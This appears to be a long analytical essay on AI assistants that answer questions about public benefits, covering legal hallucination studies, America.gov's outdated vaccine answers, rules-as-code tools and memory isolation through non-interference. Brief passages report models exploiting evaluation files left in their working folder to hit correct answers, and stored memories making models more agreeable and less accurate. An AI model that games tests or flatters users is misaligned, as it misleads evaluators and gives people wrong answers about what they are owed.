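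The share of faulty answers ranged from 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code to 48.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with semantic search on the GDPR. Most faulty answers contained a single bad claim, including 11 of the 14 that GPT-5 produced in its best setting.

Changing the search method made a large difference, even with the same questions and library. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 gave faulty answers 20.1% of the time with keyword search and 36.2% with semantic search. GPT-4 did better with semantic search, giving faulty answers 20.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for keyword search. Neither method was safer in general, but the passages a model receives clearly affect how well it answers.

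The exact percentages may be unreliable. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count of only the claims that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, this count can never exceed the broader one, but it does in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and legal text. The differences between weak and strong systems are probably more reliable than any single rate.

They also looked at questions based on a mistaken assumption, such as how the GDPR makes companies file their assessments in a public registry, which it doesn't. The main benchmark had only 13 of these, too few to support many conclusions. In a second set of 142 questions written by a legal expert, the six systems tested gave faulty answers to between 6.5% and 54.8% of the false-premise questions, depending on the system and the legal text. A parent makes the same kind of mistake when she asks, "since I have 120 days to claim,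 can I wait until spring?" Retrieval gives the model the 90-day limit, but the model must still detect the conflict and correct it in the answer.

Error rates differed by the type of user each question represented, but not always in the expected direction. On the civil code, Llama with keyword search gave faulty answers to 80% of citizens' questions and 26.2% of legal experts' questions. GPT-5 with the same search gave faulty answers to 2.9% of citizens' questions and 11.7% of experts' questions. Because the two groups' questions differed, these results don't show whether two people with the same question would get the same answer.

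*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) offers some support for putting legal text in the prompt. Every model had its lowest hallucination rate in the "FS+Law" condition, which apparently supplied worked examples and the relevant law. Overall, 14.8% of the models' references to laws were false or misquoted, compared with 66.9% of their references to court precedents. Relying on a model's memory of court rulings would therefore be a serious risk.

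An earlier Stanford study of legal research tools, which Das and colleagues cite, found errors in the answers to about one in six queries. It tested older products, and the newer tests also used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do better, but no comparable measurement exists for a working benefits assistant.

### Which source prevails

Official sources differ in legal force. A statute is law that a legislature has passed, and a regulation is law that a minister or agency makes under a statute. Guidance explains the law and how the authority intends to apply it. If the regulation allows late claims for good cause and the guidance page leaves this out, a claimant can still rely on the regulation.

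GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance. This choice is reasonable because guidance is easier to read than the law, brings together rules that may be scattered across several laws, and sometimes records that an office treats people more generously than the law requires. But if the guidance leaves something out, every answer will leave it out too. One remedy is to explain the rule from the guidance and check its conditions and exceptions against the law.

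The assistant also needs the version of the rule that governs the user's case, which may not be the latest one. Suppose the legislature raises the point at which the grant starts to fall from 20,000 to 21,000, for babies born from 1 January. Tom's baby was born on 20 December, and he asks about the grant on 29 January. Under the newest page, he would get 500 a year, but the rule for December births still gives him 400.

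The right answer can also depend on location. MyCity's chatbot told businesses that they could refuse cash. That may be right in some places, but New York City had passed a law against it in 2020.

Courts can also suspend or strike down a rule while the agency's page stays online. An assistant that takes all this into account would choose its source roughly in this order:

1. Keep the sources that apply in the right place.
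2. Keep the versions that govern the relevant date.
3. Remove whatever a court has suspended or struck down, and bring back anything its order restores.
4. Where the remaining sources conflict, prefer statute to regulation and regulation to guidance.
5. Between sources of equal rank, prefer the newer.

Lawyers would add refinements, such as preferring a specific rule to a general one and, in a federal country, asking which level of government has the final say. But recency should be one of the last criteria applied, and a system that applies it too early can make serious errors.

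### A court order that the newest page left out

In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes asking the new federal assistant 37 questions. The assistant draws on about 29,000 government websites. When she asked in three ways whether newborns should get a hepatitis B shot, it relied each time on fact sheets from December 2025, which no longer recommended the shot for every newborn. Its answers never mentioned that a court had since restored the recommendation.

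The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets the US childhood vaccine schedule after hearing from an advisory committee. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had replaced all of the committee's members in 2025, and medical groups sued. The official record then developed as follows:

| Date | Official act | Effect on the shot at birth |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The new committee votes 8 to 3 for a change, and the CDC adopts it | No longer routine for every newborn |
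| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the routine childhood schedule from 17 vaccines to 11 | Hepatitis B leaves the routine list |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge blocks both changes | Routine for every newborn again |
| 10 August 2026 | President Trump signs an order calling for similar cuts | None |

*Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, explains that the December vote had turned the birth dose from a routine recommendation into a decision for families to make with a clinician. CBS News notes that the government has appealed the ruling. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the appeal covers only the judge's block on 13 committee appointments, not his rulings on the vote or the January schedule.

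When Gounder asked the chatbot how it chooses between pages, it replied that it prefers pages from the agency running the programme and, after that, "the most recent official source". This reply is weak evidence, because a chatbot can make up an account of how it works, but the three answers do fit the rule it gave.

The recommendation in force here was the older one, although preferring the newest page usually works because agencies usually update a page when the policy changes. By August the president's order was an even newer official document, and it was also misleading because it called for cuts that it could not itself make. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, reports legal experts' view that executive orders can direct agencies but are not laws, and that the schedule remained as it was in July 2025.

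Adding court judgments to the library would probably not have been enough. Part of the case was about whether the committee's membership met a law on balanced advisory panels, so the judgment may have little in common with a parent's question about a shot. Semantic search would tend to rank the CDC fact sheet far above it. A more dependable fix is for someone to mark the fact sheet itself as suspended, with the date of the order and a link to the version the order restored. The system can then drop the suspended page before ranking, much as GOV.UK Chat already filters pages by type.

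On this question, America.gov was consistent. Three wordings produced the same answer, and it was wrong every time.

The assistant made a different mistake about insulin. It told Gounder that "most" Medicare Part D plans, which cover prescription drugs for older Americans, cap insulin at $35 a month, and limited the cap to "participating plans". That describes a voluntary 2021 pilot that about 38% of plans joined. In 2022, Congress extended the cap to every Part D plan. The assistant described the old programme instead of the statute that replaced it, so giving less weight to recent pages would not have helped.

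Many of the other answers were good. The assistant put emergency instructions first for chest pain and for a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, and it correctly answered questions about Medicare enrolment dates and Medicaid appeals. Gounder's questions were one journalist's selection from around the launch, so they reveal particular faults but don't measure the error rate. A White House official told CBS News that the site "will continue to be updated".

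### When official pages disagree

Gounder also asked about vaccines and autism. Kennedy had ordered a change to a CDC page in November 2025. The page now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", while other CDC pages still report that studies have found no link. America.gov quoted both versions and added that health officials in New York and Colorado consider the new wording inconsistent with the research. It concluded, "I cannot verify a single federal conclusion that covers every vaccine."

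Disclosing the conflict was better than silently picking the newer page, but it still left a parent without a clear answer to a question on which the research is clear. Legislatures and courts have the authority to decide which rule is in force, so an order of precedence can settle that question, but it can't settle whether a vaccine causes a disease. An assistant limited to official pages depends on whatever its agencies choose to publish.

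Conflicts over ordinary rules are easier to handle. If one page gives parents 90 days to claim the grant and another gives 60, the assistant should follow the regulation. If the regulation is unclear, the assistant can show everyone both figures, name the office that can resolve the matter, and suggest claiming within 60 days to be safe.

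## Computing eligibility from stated facts

A language model given the right passage can often work out what a parent would get, but user context in the same prompt could affect the arithmetic. A safer design uses an ordinary program for the calculation and the model for the conversation.

*Rules as code* means writing legal rules as software that computes an outcome from stated facts. Tax offices have done this for decades. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes an income tax system with about 90,000 lines of coded rules, which officials revise every year as the law changes. Publishing such code as an official counterpart to the legal text is a newer idea. New Zealand started its Better Rules programme in 2018, and New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming in 2020. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most projects are still pilots and concentrate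 on rules such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

### The grant as a function

The program should be *stateless*, which means that it computes each result only from the inputs for that request and carries nothing over from earlier ones. It takes the legally relevant facts *f* and a dated version of the rule *v*. It returns an outcome, an amount and a *trace*, which lists the conditions it applied and the result of each:

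(outcome, amount, trace) = D(*f*, *v*).

User context *u* is not an input, so it can't change the result.

In pseudocode, a simplified notation for programs, the grant looks like this:

```
grant(income, birth_date, claim_date, version):
    excess = max(0, income - version.threshold)
    amount = max(0, 600 - 0.10 * excess)
    days   = claim_date - birth_date

    if amount == 0:      outcome = "no grant"
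    else if days <= 90:  outcome = "grant payable"
    else:                outcome = "refer: good cause?"

    return outcome, amount, trace
```

Here "income" is the household's gross income for the year. Suppose Ines and Tom each have 23,000 and both ask on 18 February, 60 days after their babies were born on 20 December. Their income is 3,000 above the threshold, so the grant falls by 0.10 × 3,000 = 300, and both parents get 300. They also get the same trace:

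| Condition | Fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | Born 20 December | Births up to 31 December, threshold 20,000 |
| Income | 23,000 gross | 3,000 over the threshold, grant falls by 300 |
| Deadline | Day 60 | Within 90 days |
| Outcome | | Grant payable, 300 |

The program calculates the amount before it checks the deadline. A parent with an income of 27,000 who misses the deadline gets nothing whether or not she had good cause, so nobody needs to ask her about an illness.

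The claim date is an input because a program that read the computer's clock would give a different answer next year. With the date and the rule version on record, an official can rerun the case and get the same result. The rule version also affects the result. Under the higher January threshold of 21,000, a parent with the same 23,000 and a baby born on 2 January gets 400, and her trace shows why.

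A rule version has to include any transitional clauses as well as the current thresholds. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, then compared the results with 10,901 yearly statements by listed companies. When Korea changed its size tests in 2015, a transitional clause let companies keep their old status until March 2018. Adding that clause raised agreement in the affected years from 83–86% to 89–90%. Applying the 2025 revenue ceilings to all the earlier years barely changed how well the size test matched the statements. For a benefits office, leaving out a transitional clause could likewise be a more serious mistake than using thresholds from the wrong year.

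The trace also gives people something to dispute. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that in California's food assistance programme, the notice a household receives is often the only visible account of how the agency applied the rules. Tom can see from his trace that the office counted 23,000. Since the function stores nothing, the office has to keep the trace and rule version separately for each result, or hand them to the parent as a receipt. Whether the assistant may reuse those facts for a later question is a separate decision.

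### OpenFisca, Catala and decision tables

OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine that began in France, breaks a benefit into named variables, such as gross household income or the amount of the grant. Each calculated variable has a formula written in Python. Thresholds are stored in separate files, which list each value with its start date. To raise the grant's threshold, an official adds one dated line and leaves the old one in place. For a baby born in December, the formula can then use the threshold in force that month.

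Catala is a programming language that French researchers designed with lawyers in mind. Programmers place each piece of code beside the legal paragraph it implements, so a lawyer can check the two together. *Catala* (2021) explains that the language uses *default logic*, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies, as is often the case in statutes. The grant's 90-day limit and its good-cause exception might be in different paragraphs, and Catala code can keep them separate, whereas the pseudocode above merges them. If two exceptions apply at once and nothing ranks them, a Catala program reports a conflict instead of applying one of them. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that searches for such conflicts automatically, and tests it on code that includes a Catala version of French housing benefits.

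A decision table needs no programming at all, and a common standard called Decision Model and Notation lets software run one directly. For December births, the grant's table has five rows:

| Gross household income | Days since birth | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or less | 90 or fewer | Grant payable | 600 |
| 20,000 or less | More than 90 | Refer: good cause? | 600 if accepted |
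| Between 20,000 and 26,000 | 90 or fewer | Grant payable | 600 − 0.10 × excess |
| Between 20,000 and 26,000 | More than 90 | Refer: good cause? | 600 − 0.10 × excess, if accepted |
| 26,000 or more | Any | No grant | 0 |

A caseworker can read a table and spot a wrong figure, and software can check that every combination of facts matches exactly one row. Tables become unwieldy when many conditions interact, which the other two tools handle better.

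Writing a second, independent version of a rule is a good way to find mistakes, whatever the notation. Bae notes that Catala's developers compared their French family benefits program with the official simulator. The two matched, and the work uncovered a rule that OpenFisca's version had left out.

Perron and Logie (2024) encoded a legislative provision in Blawx, a rules-as-code tool, and compared its output with ChatGPT's. Blawx was accurate, while ChatGPT made significant errors. When ChatGPT put Blawx's results into plain language, the answers stayed as accurate as Blawx's. This was one small comparison with an old model, but a government assistant would need the same division of labour, and the function makes it possible.

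### Turning a conversation into facts

Suppose Tom writes "we take home 23,000" and the assistant puts 23,000 in the income field. The code correctly calculates a grant of 300 from that number, but his household's gross income is 27,000, so the grant should be 0.

Ines, with the same 27,000, copies the gross figure from her records and gets the right answer. Invariance has failed even though the function never received user context. If *m* is a parent's messages and E is the step that turns them into facts, the function works from E(*m*, *u*), which may differ from the true facts *f*. Anything about the person that affects E can therefore still affect the grant.

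One protection is a *typed field*, which accepts only certain kinds of value. A field that accepts any number gives little protection here, because it would accept 23,000 whether that was gross or take-home pay. The income field should have separate parts for the amount, the period and the basis, with "gross", "take-home" and "not sure" as the only choices for the basis. Tom's figure is then recorded as "take-home", and the program stops until he supplies a gross figure. The model shouldn't guess at the conversion.

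Fixed questions prevent some of these errors. The office writes one question for gross income, tests it on parents and has the assistant ask everyone the same thing: "What was your household's total income before tax last year?" The model can add help underneath for anyone who doesn't know where to find the figure, but it shouldn't reword the question to make it friendlier.

Before the program runs, the assistant should also show the parent what it has recorded, such as "Household income before tax: 23,000 a year", and ask whether that is right. This is the weakest of these checks because people click "yes" without reading. It works better when the screen names the document and the line where the figure appears.

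Even with good questions, an assistant can't safely reuse an answer about income for another benefit that defines income differently. The Beeck Center's *Benefit Eligibility Rules* (2022) urged the US government to align its definitions of income and household more closely across programmes. Until that happens, an assistant has to ask again, and people will reasonably wonder why.

The rules program can help determine which questions to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) describes ProADA, a system tested on 82 benefits and other opportunities open to New Yorkers. A language model first turns each programme's requirements into a Python function, which the system runs with no facts about the person. When the function stops at the first missing fact, the model writes a question about it, and the system converts the person's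 reply into a permitted value. The system then runs the function again with that value, repeating the process until the function returns a result.

On simulated households, ProADA scored 55.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing eligible people and wrongly finding people eligible. GPT-4o scored 35.7 when it reasoned step by step without a program and 40.8 when it answered directly. Without a program, the models often signalled that they were ready to decide before collecting the facts. Even with one, they sometimes requested a child's age before establishing whether the household had a child.

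A score of 55.6 is still far too low for a benefits office. But the score reflects coding mistakes as well as conversation mistakes, because GPT-4o wrote ProADA's functions. An office that supplied its own tested code would face only the conversation mistakes.

Newer models also do much better when they can ask questions. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests them on the US food assistance scheme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Its June 2026 study gave 12 models 230 questions and measured the share of the experts' criteria each answer met. On average, the models met 28.2% when they had to answer at once, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could hold a conversation and 58.4% with both conversation and search. By 12 October the best model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.93% with both.

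The test probably overstates the benefit of conversation somewhat. Another model played the client, and in the sample that Vals AI published, the client's briefing contained parts of the expected answer, so the client's follow-up questions may have steered the tested model towards what the graders wanted. A missed criterion can also be an omission rather than an error. Even so, the gain from conversation is so much larger than the gain from search that an operator should probably work on the questions its assistant asks first.

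### Can a language model write the code?

Coding a whole benefits system by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so agencies would like models to do some of it. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, released by Georgetown University in March 2025, describes four experiments on this. The researchers used seven states' rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They tested GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2024.

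In the first experiment, the researchers simply asked the models about eligibility. The answers were mostly on topic, and the researchers gave them average scores above 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. The completeness score fell to 2 when the question was who is eligible overall.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the states' official manuals through RAG. Depending on the state, its SNAP answers averaged 4.16 to 4.84 for accuracy but only 1.74 to 3.16 for completeness. When the model was asked for Georgia's eligibility criteria, the first criterion it listed was being 53 to 59 years old. It had apparently retrieved a passage about work requirements and presented it as the full criteria. The two people who marked the answers were not experts in the states' policies.

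The third experiment gave GPT-4o a handmade template with blanks for items such as the income limit for each family size. The researchers assessed the results for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. The model got none of the income or asset limits right from memory, but it filled in nearly everything correctly when given the manuals. In one of the few failures, the document collection lacked the passage on how long an award lasts in Georgia, and the model entered a wrong value instead of leaving the blank empty. A template therefore needs a "not found" option, and someone has to check that the model uses it.

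The task in the fourth experiment was to write a working program that decides whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. A short prompt produced code that ran but gave incorrect results. Detailed instructions produced partly correct code. A third approach, which went from a summary to pseudocode and then to Python, produced a program that didn't run.

GPT-4o was evidently much better at filling in a structure that people had designed than at designing one. The Digital Benefits Network recommends using models to assist experts and developers, with people reviewing the output. Reviewing a threshold can be quick, because a lawyer can compare one number with one sentence of the manual.

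The models in those experiments are now well out of date, but the closest newer evidence comes from other areas of law. In November 2026, Bae had four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write Python functions for the Korean company rules. The study compared several ways of choosing which provisions to give the models. In the main planned comparison, no method worked better across all four.

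Bae also had to discard a first round of tests because the models had been working inside the project's own folder, and the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of the 78 logs. In that round, the model without any legal text named the correct revenue ceiling every time, but when isolated from the folder it did so only 60% of the time. An agency that tests AI-written rules has to keep the answers where the model can't reach them.

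Stronger models also still make mistakes on tax returns. *TaxBench*, from the DAPLab research lab at Columbia University, tests whether AI agents can ask for missing information and prepare a correct return. DAPLab found that the stronger models' errors cluster in a few provisions. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction, for example, was 5.2 times its average. Clustered errors are easier to deal with than scattered ones because a reviewer who knows where they occur can concentrate on those provisions.

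Code that runs may still misstate the law. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, which means only that it followed the language's grammar. The paper proposes using a *solver*, a program that searches for inputs that break a stated property, to check, for instance, that nobody's tax is negative. For the grant, a solver could confirm that the amount stays between 0 and 600 and never rises with income. But a program that starts the reduction at the wrong income, such as 18,000, would pass both checks, so finding that mistake takes worked examples from people who know the rule.

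An office can do a fair amount of this checking because it is needed only when the rule or the code changes. If a model drafts the threshold incorrectly, a reviewer can catch the error before any parent sees the result, but a model that records incomes incorrectly can make a new mistake in every conversation. I therefore expect collecting facts to be the greater long-run risk, even if writing the code looks harder.

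### When the rule needs judgement

If Tom asks on day 120, the function reaches "good cause" and stops. It returns 300 as the amount he would get if the office accepts his reason, and it refers the case to an official. The assistant can tell him that he may still claim and explain who will decide. It can also ask for his reason, but it shouldn't guess at his chances.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal concepts as having a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt", and *Metis AI* (2026) applies this distinction to automation. A parent who spent the whole 90 days in intensive care is surely in the core of "good cause", but one who misread the deadline on a badly translated leaflet is in the penumbra, where the text of the regulation doesn't settle her case.

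A list of accepted reasons can't fully replace the phrase. SNAP's federal regulations, which excuse people from some work requirements for good cause, give examples such as illness, a household emergency and a lack of transport. Those examples aren't exhaustive, and a program that treated them as a complete list would turn away people whom the law protects. If the grant office publishes reasons that it always accepts, the code can accept those automatically. It should refer all other reasons to an official rather than reject them.

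Past decisions aren't a safe substitute for judgement either. Bae also examined German rules that require a hospital to expect a minimum number of certain operations. Insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of below-threshold hospital sites still entitled to operate rose from 34% to 64%. A program trained on the early decisions would have been badly wrong by the end.

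Some fields that look factual also require judgement. The grant depends on household income, but the regulation may not say whether a partner who stays four nights a week belongs to the household. If it doesn't, a yes-or-no question about living together makes parents decide a legal point, and they may decide it differently, so that case also needs a referral.

Referral takes officials' time, and two officials may disagree about the same illness. The function can ensure that both parents reach the good-cause question on the same terms, but not that they get the same answer.

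### One interpretation for everyone

Coding even the simple parts of the grant required choices. The pseudocode counts the day after the birth as day 1 and accepts a claim on day 90. Another programmer might count the day of the birth as day 1, which would make that same claim a day late. If the regulation says only "within 90 days of the birth", the programmer has settled a legal question for every parent who claims, probably without noticing.

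The main objection to rules as code is the legal scholar Laurence Diver's concern, cited in *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), that code runs deterministically and offers none of the interpretive latitude of a legal text. When a function applies a rule, a parent can't argue about what "within" means, as she could with an official.

Experienced coders disagree widely about how to encode the same law. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three of them independently encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly. When the comparison allowed for different wording with the same meaning, about half of their terms matched, but only 3% of their rules did. Some of this disagreement reflects programming style, since two different-looking programs can give the same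 results, but it is hard to believe that style explains all of it.

Supporters of rules as code reply that somebody has to interpret the text anyway. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants governments to publish official code because, without it, every office and software company has to work out the rule alone. The argument is stronger for a government assistant, because a language model that works from the text can interpret it differently in each conversation. With official code, the government at least chooses one interpretation, which people can find and challenge.

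The written law can also keep its authority. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes dividing the work so that code covers the prescriptive rules and natural-language text continues to cover the rest. It also discusses having lawyers and programmers write the code together. If a court later decides that day 1 is the day of the birth, the office changes the code. This works only if parents can see which interpretation the office chose and can appeal it.

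Coding a rule can also expose ambiguities nobody had noticed. The Korean transitional clause had two plausible readings, which differed on what happened to companies after March 2018. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settled the point. In the 189 cases where the readings gave different results, the companies' own statements supported one reading in 130 and the other in 59. Officials could have resolved the ambiguity with one more sentence if they had noticed it when drafting the clause. For the grant, the office could code both ways of counting days and refer only the few parents whose results differ.

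These are good replies, but the objection largely stands where agencies keep their eligibility code private. The Digital Benefits Network reported in 2025 that no US government agency made its eligibility code open source.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm one wrong rule can do when a government applies it to everyone. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. By law, their earnings were assessed each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. Unless a person provided better figures, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

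A woman might earn 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her income for the year would be 26,000, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The system would infer that she had earned 1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and had failed to report it. She would receive a demand for money she didn't owe, and would have to find old payslips to avoid paying it. Averaging would not cause this error for someone with steady earnings all year.

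Robodebt used no language model, and its averaging satisfied invariance. Its error resembled the confusion between gross and take-home pay, but officials had built the wrong figure into the procedure. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts.

Catala's layout might have made the fault easier to see, because no paragraph of the law would have stood beside the line that divided by 26, but people saw the fault without it. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that some of the debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts, and it continued averaging until it conceded a Federal Court case in November 2019.

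## Keeping memory out of the determination

The grant function gives Ines and Tom the same amount because user context is not one of its inputs. The rest of the assistant may still have months of their earlier chats, and in experiments outside government, material like this made language models more agreeable and less accurate. The operator therefore has to decide which steps may read those chats.

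Suppose Tom asks about the grant when his baby is 40 days old. His household's gross income last year was 22,000, so he should get 400. Months ago, in a chat about childcare, he wrote that they were "on about 24,000", which turned out to be a bad guess. At 24,000 the grant would be only 200. What becomes of that remark depends on how the operator limits memory:

| Option | What enters the determination | What can still leak |
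|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | The question and the facts Tom gives in this conversation | His wording, and unrelated things he typed earlier in the conversation |
| Memory for rendering only | The same | A reworded reply that loses a condition or picks up the 24,000 |
| Permitted fields that Tom confirms each time | The same, plus the stored values he confirms | An old value that he confirms without checking |
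| Memories that the model selects | Whatever the model treats as relevant | Potentially everything in the store |

The first option is the easiest to check because there is no memory store to keep out of the determination, but Tom has to enter his facts again.

Under the second option, the determination step produces a fixed answer: 400 a year, 50 days left to claim, and later claims only for good cause. The rendering step words this answer for Tom and can also read notes from memory, which should cover only style, such as "likes short replies". If the rendering model receives the old chats themselves, it may mention that Tom's household earns 24,000, and he won't know which income figure the assistant used.

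Rendering can also affect later determinations. The reply Tom receives becomes part of the conversation, and the model may process it again when he asks a follow-up question. If a note that Tom prefers short replies led the model to drop the good-cause exception, the next answer may be based on a text that lacks it. The operator can prevent this by keeping the fixed answer in the model's context instead of the wording Tom saw.

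### Non-interference

Computer security has an exact way to state that one input must not affect a given output, called *non-interference*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does with a certain set of commands affects what the second group can see.

Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the first group's commands deleted. The condition is that, for every *w* and every user in the second group,

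what the user sees after *w* = what the user sees after purge(*w*).

Security engineers mostly use this to keep secrets from reaching people who aren't cleared to read them. A benefits office can use it for consistency. The protected input is memory, and the output is the determination. Write *M* for everything the assistant has stored from earlier conversations and ∅ for an empty store. Then, for every *M*,

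determination(*q*, *f*, *M*) = determination(*q*, *f*, ∅).

If each determination has to match the one made with no memories, Ines's memories and Tom's can't lead to different determinations on the same question and facts. This condition is only part of invariance, which also rules out effects from writing style and the rest of the user context.

Goguen and Meseguer name three problems that their approach doesn't address. The first, keeping a system secure when parts of it fail, matters little here. The second is that someone may infer protected information from permitted information. A model without access to Tom's profile may still infer much of its content from his spelling. The third is user authentication. If Tom's partner picks up his phone and asks about her own benefits, a proof of non-interference doesn't establish whether the assistant has her facts or Tom's.

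### Why separate calls work and instructions may not

If the operator's software puts nothing from memory into the determination prompt, directly or indirectly, Tom's old remark cannot affect the answer. An engineer can confirm this by reading the code that assembles the prompt, without understanding what happens inside the model.

The same check has to cover every earlier step. If the model that extracts Tom's income can read his old chats, it may turn "same as before" into 24,000, and a perfectly isolated calculation will then return 200. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of the *unwinding theorem*, which lets engineers prove non-interference by checking single steps instead of every possible history. Applied to an assistant, it has roughly three requirements:

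- Writing to memory must not change anything the determination can read.
- A step that prepares the determination's inputs must not draw on memory.
- The same visible inputs must always give the same output.

The grant function meets the third requirement, but a language model that picks its words partly at random does not. Separate calls prevent memory from changing the answers, but the answers can still vary by chance, which is another reason to let a program do the calculation.

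GOV.UK Chat shows that splitting the work is practical. The transparency record from the Government Digital Service (GDS) lists routing, answering and checking as separate tasks for its language models. The answering model receives each passage as a structured record. GDS says its work on instructions and structured formats made answers more accurate, complete and reliable. The structure gives engineers a definite place to exclude earlier messages, but doesn't by itself keep them out of any step.

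Restricting a component to a fixed set of outputs also helps, because a router that reads memory but can return only one of five labels passes on very little of that memory. The router can still harm Tom if his history changes the label from "answer from guidance" to "request for advice", because he may then get no answer.

The easier alternative is to leave memory in the prompt and tell the model to disregard whatever doesn't apply. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* using RPEval, a benchmark that pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. The model has to decide whether to ignore each preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to.

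When the right choice was to ignore a preference, human annotators did so 86% of the time. The four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although the prompt told them to judge whether the memory applied. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, and no model did so in more than 12%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring memories. The three larger models fit that pattern on the first measure, where GPT-5 scored lowest of the three at 12%, but the smallest model scored only 6%.

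These were consumer requests, and "ignore all memories" is a simpler instruction than "judge whether each one applies". Current models may follow it nearly every time, but that is hard to show because no test can cover every history a citizen might bring. If an operator runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A rate just under that would still mean about 45 failures in the 15,000 questions GOV.UK Chat received around its quiet release.

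### Letting confirmed facts through

The third option doesn't satisfy strict non-interference, and isn't meant to. If Tom confirms the remembered 24,000, deleting his memory could change the result.

Rushby's report also covers what he calls *channel control*, in which information may pass from one part of a system to another only by a named route. The standard example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit, while the address goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. For the grant, the channel is a confirmation screen. Memory can supply a value to the screen, and the determination can read what Tom confirms there, but it can't read memory directly.

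Restricting information to a channel doesn't determine what the channel should do. Rushby treats that as a separate problem, and for a benefits office it is the harder one. If the assistant asks Tom, "You told us 24,000. Is that still right?", he is likely to say yes quickly. Ines, who has never mentioned her income, gets an empty box and goes to look for the document. The two parents are therefore treated differently, and Tom gets the less reliable answer even though his screen is friendlier.

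It is safer to fill in only facts that don't change, such as the baby's date of birth, and to ask everyone for their income afresh. If the office reuses a value that can change, the screen can show when and where Tom gave it. The list of permitted fields should come from the rule, so that nothing about his debts can appear on it. His hospital stay can still count, because every late claimant gets the same question about the reasons for the delay.

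### The current conversation

Session history needs different treatment because it often contains the facts of the case. Tom may give the baby's age in one message and his income in the next, and then ask "what if she goes back to work?", which is almost meaningless without the earlier messages.

Details from earlier in the same conversation can also mislead a model. Suppose Tom first asked on behalf of his sister, whose household earns 27,000, and then wrote "and what would we get?" A model that applies the sister's income to Tom's household will tell him they would get nothing.

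GDS's user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that Chat uses previous messages to interpret and answer new questions. It advises people to clear their chats before asking about something new because this will "make your answers more accurate". GDS gives no figure for the improvement, but its advice implies that old messages can make answers less accurate.

Relying on users to clear their chats also leaves the work to them. People who read help pages will do it and others won't, and this can change the answers they get. Users who clear their chats also lose access to their earlier questions and answers. A parent who wants to keep a record of what the assistant told her about the grant has to accept the risk of a less accurate answer about the next benefit.

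Session history could also work much like memory if Tom never clears his chat, because GOV.UK Chat lets people continue a conversation over several sessions. This depends on how many old messages the software passes to the model.

An operator could do the clearing itself by passing the text of the conversation only to the step that interprets the latest message. That step fills in a short form, such as "scheme: new-parent grant; household: Tom's; income: 22,000 before tax", and the determination uses only the form. When the scheme or the household changes, the software starts a new form and copies details across only with the user's approval. The interpreting step can still misread "we", but Tom can see the household and income on the form and correct them.

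### What GOV.UK Chat and America.gov keep

How long a service stores chats is a separate matter from whether those chats affect its answers. An operator could keep every chat for years as an audit record without ever showing one to the model. Even a service that deletes all chats at midnight could let complaints made in the morning distort an answer given that afternoon. Storage is mainly a privacy question, although deleting a chat does prevent the assistant from using it later.

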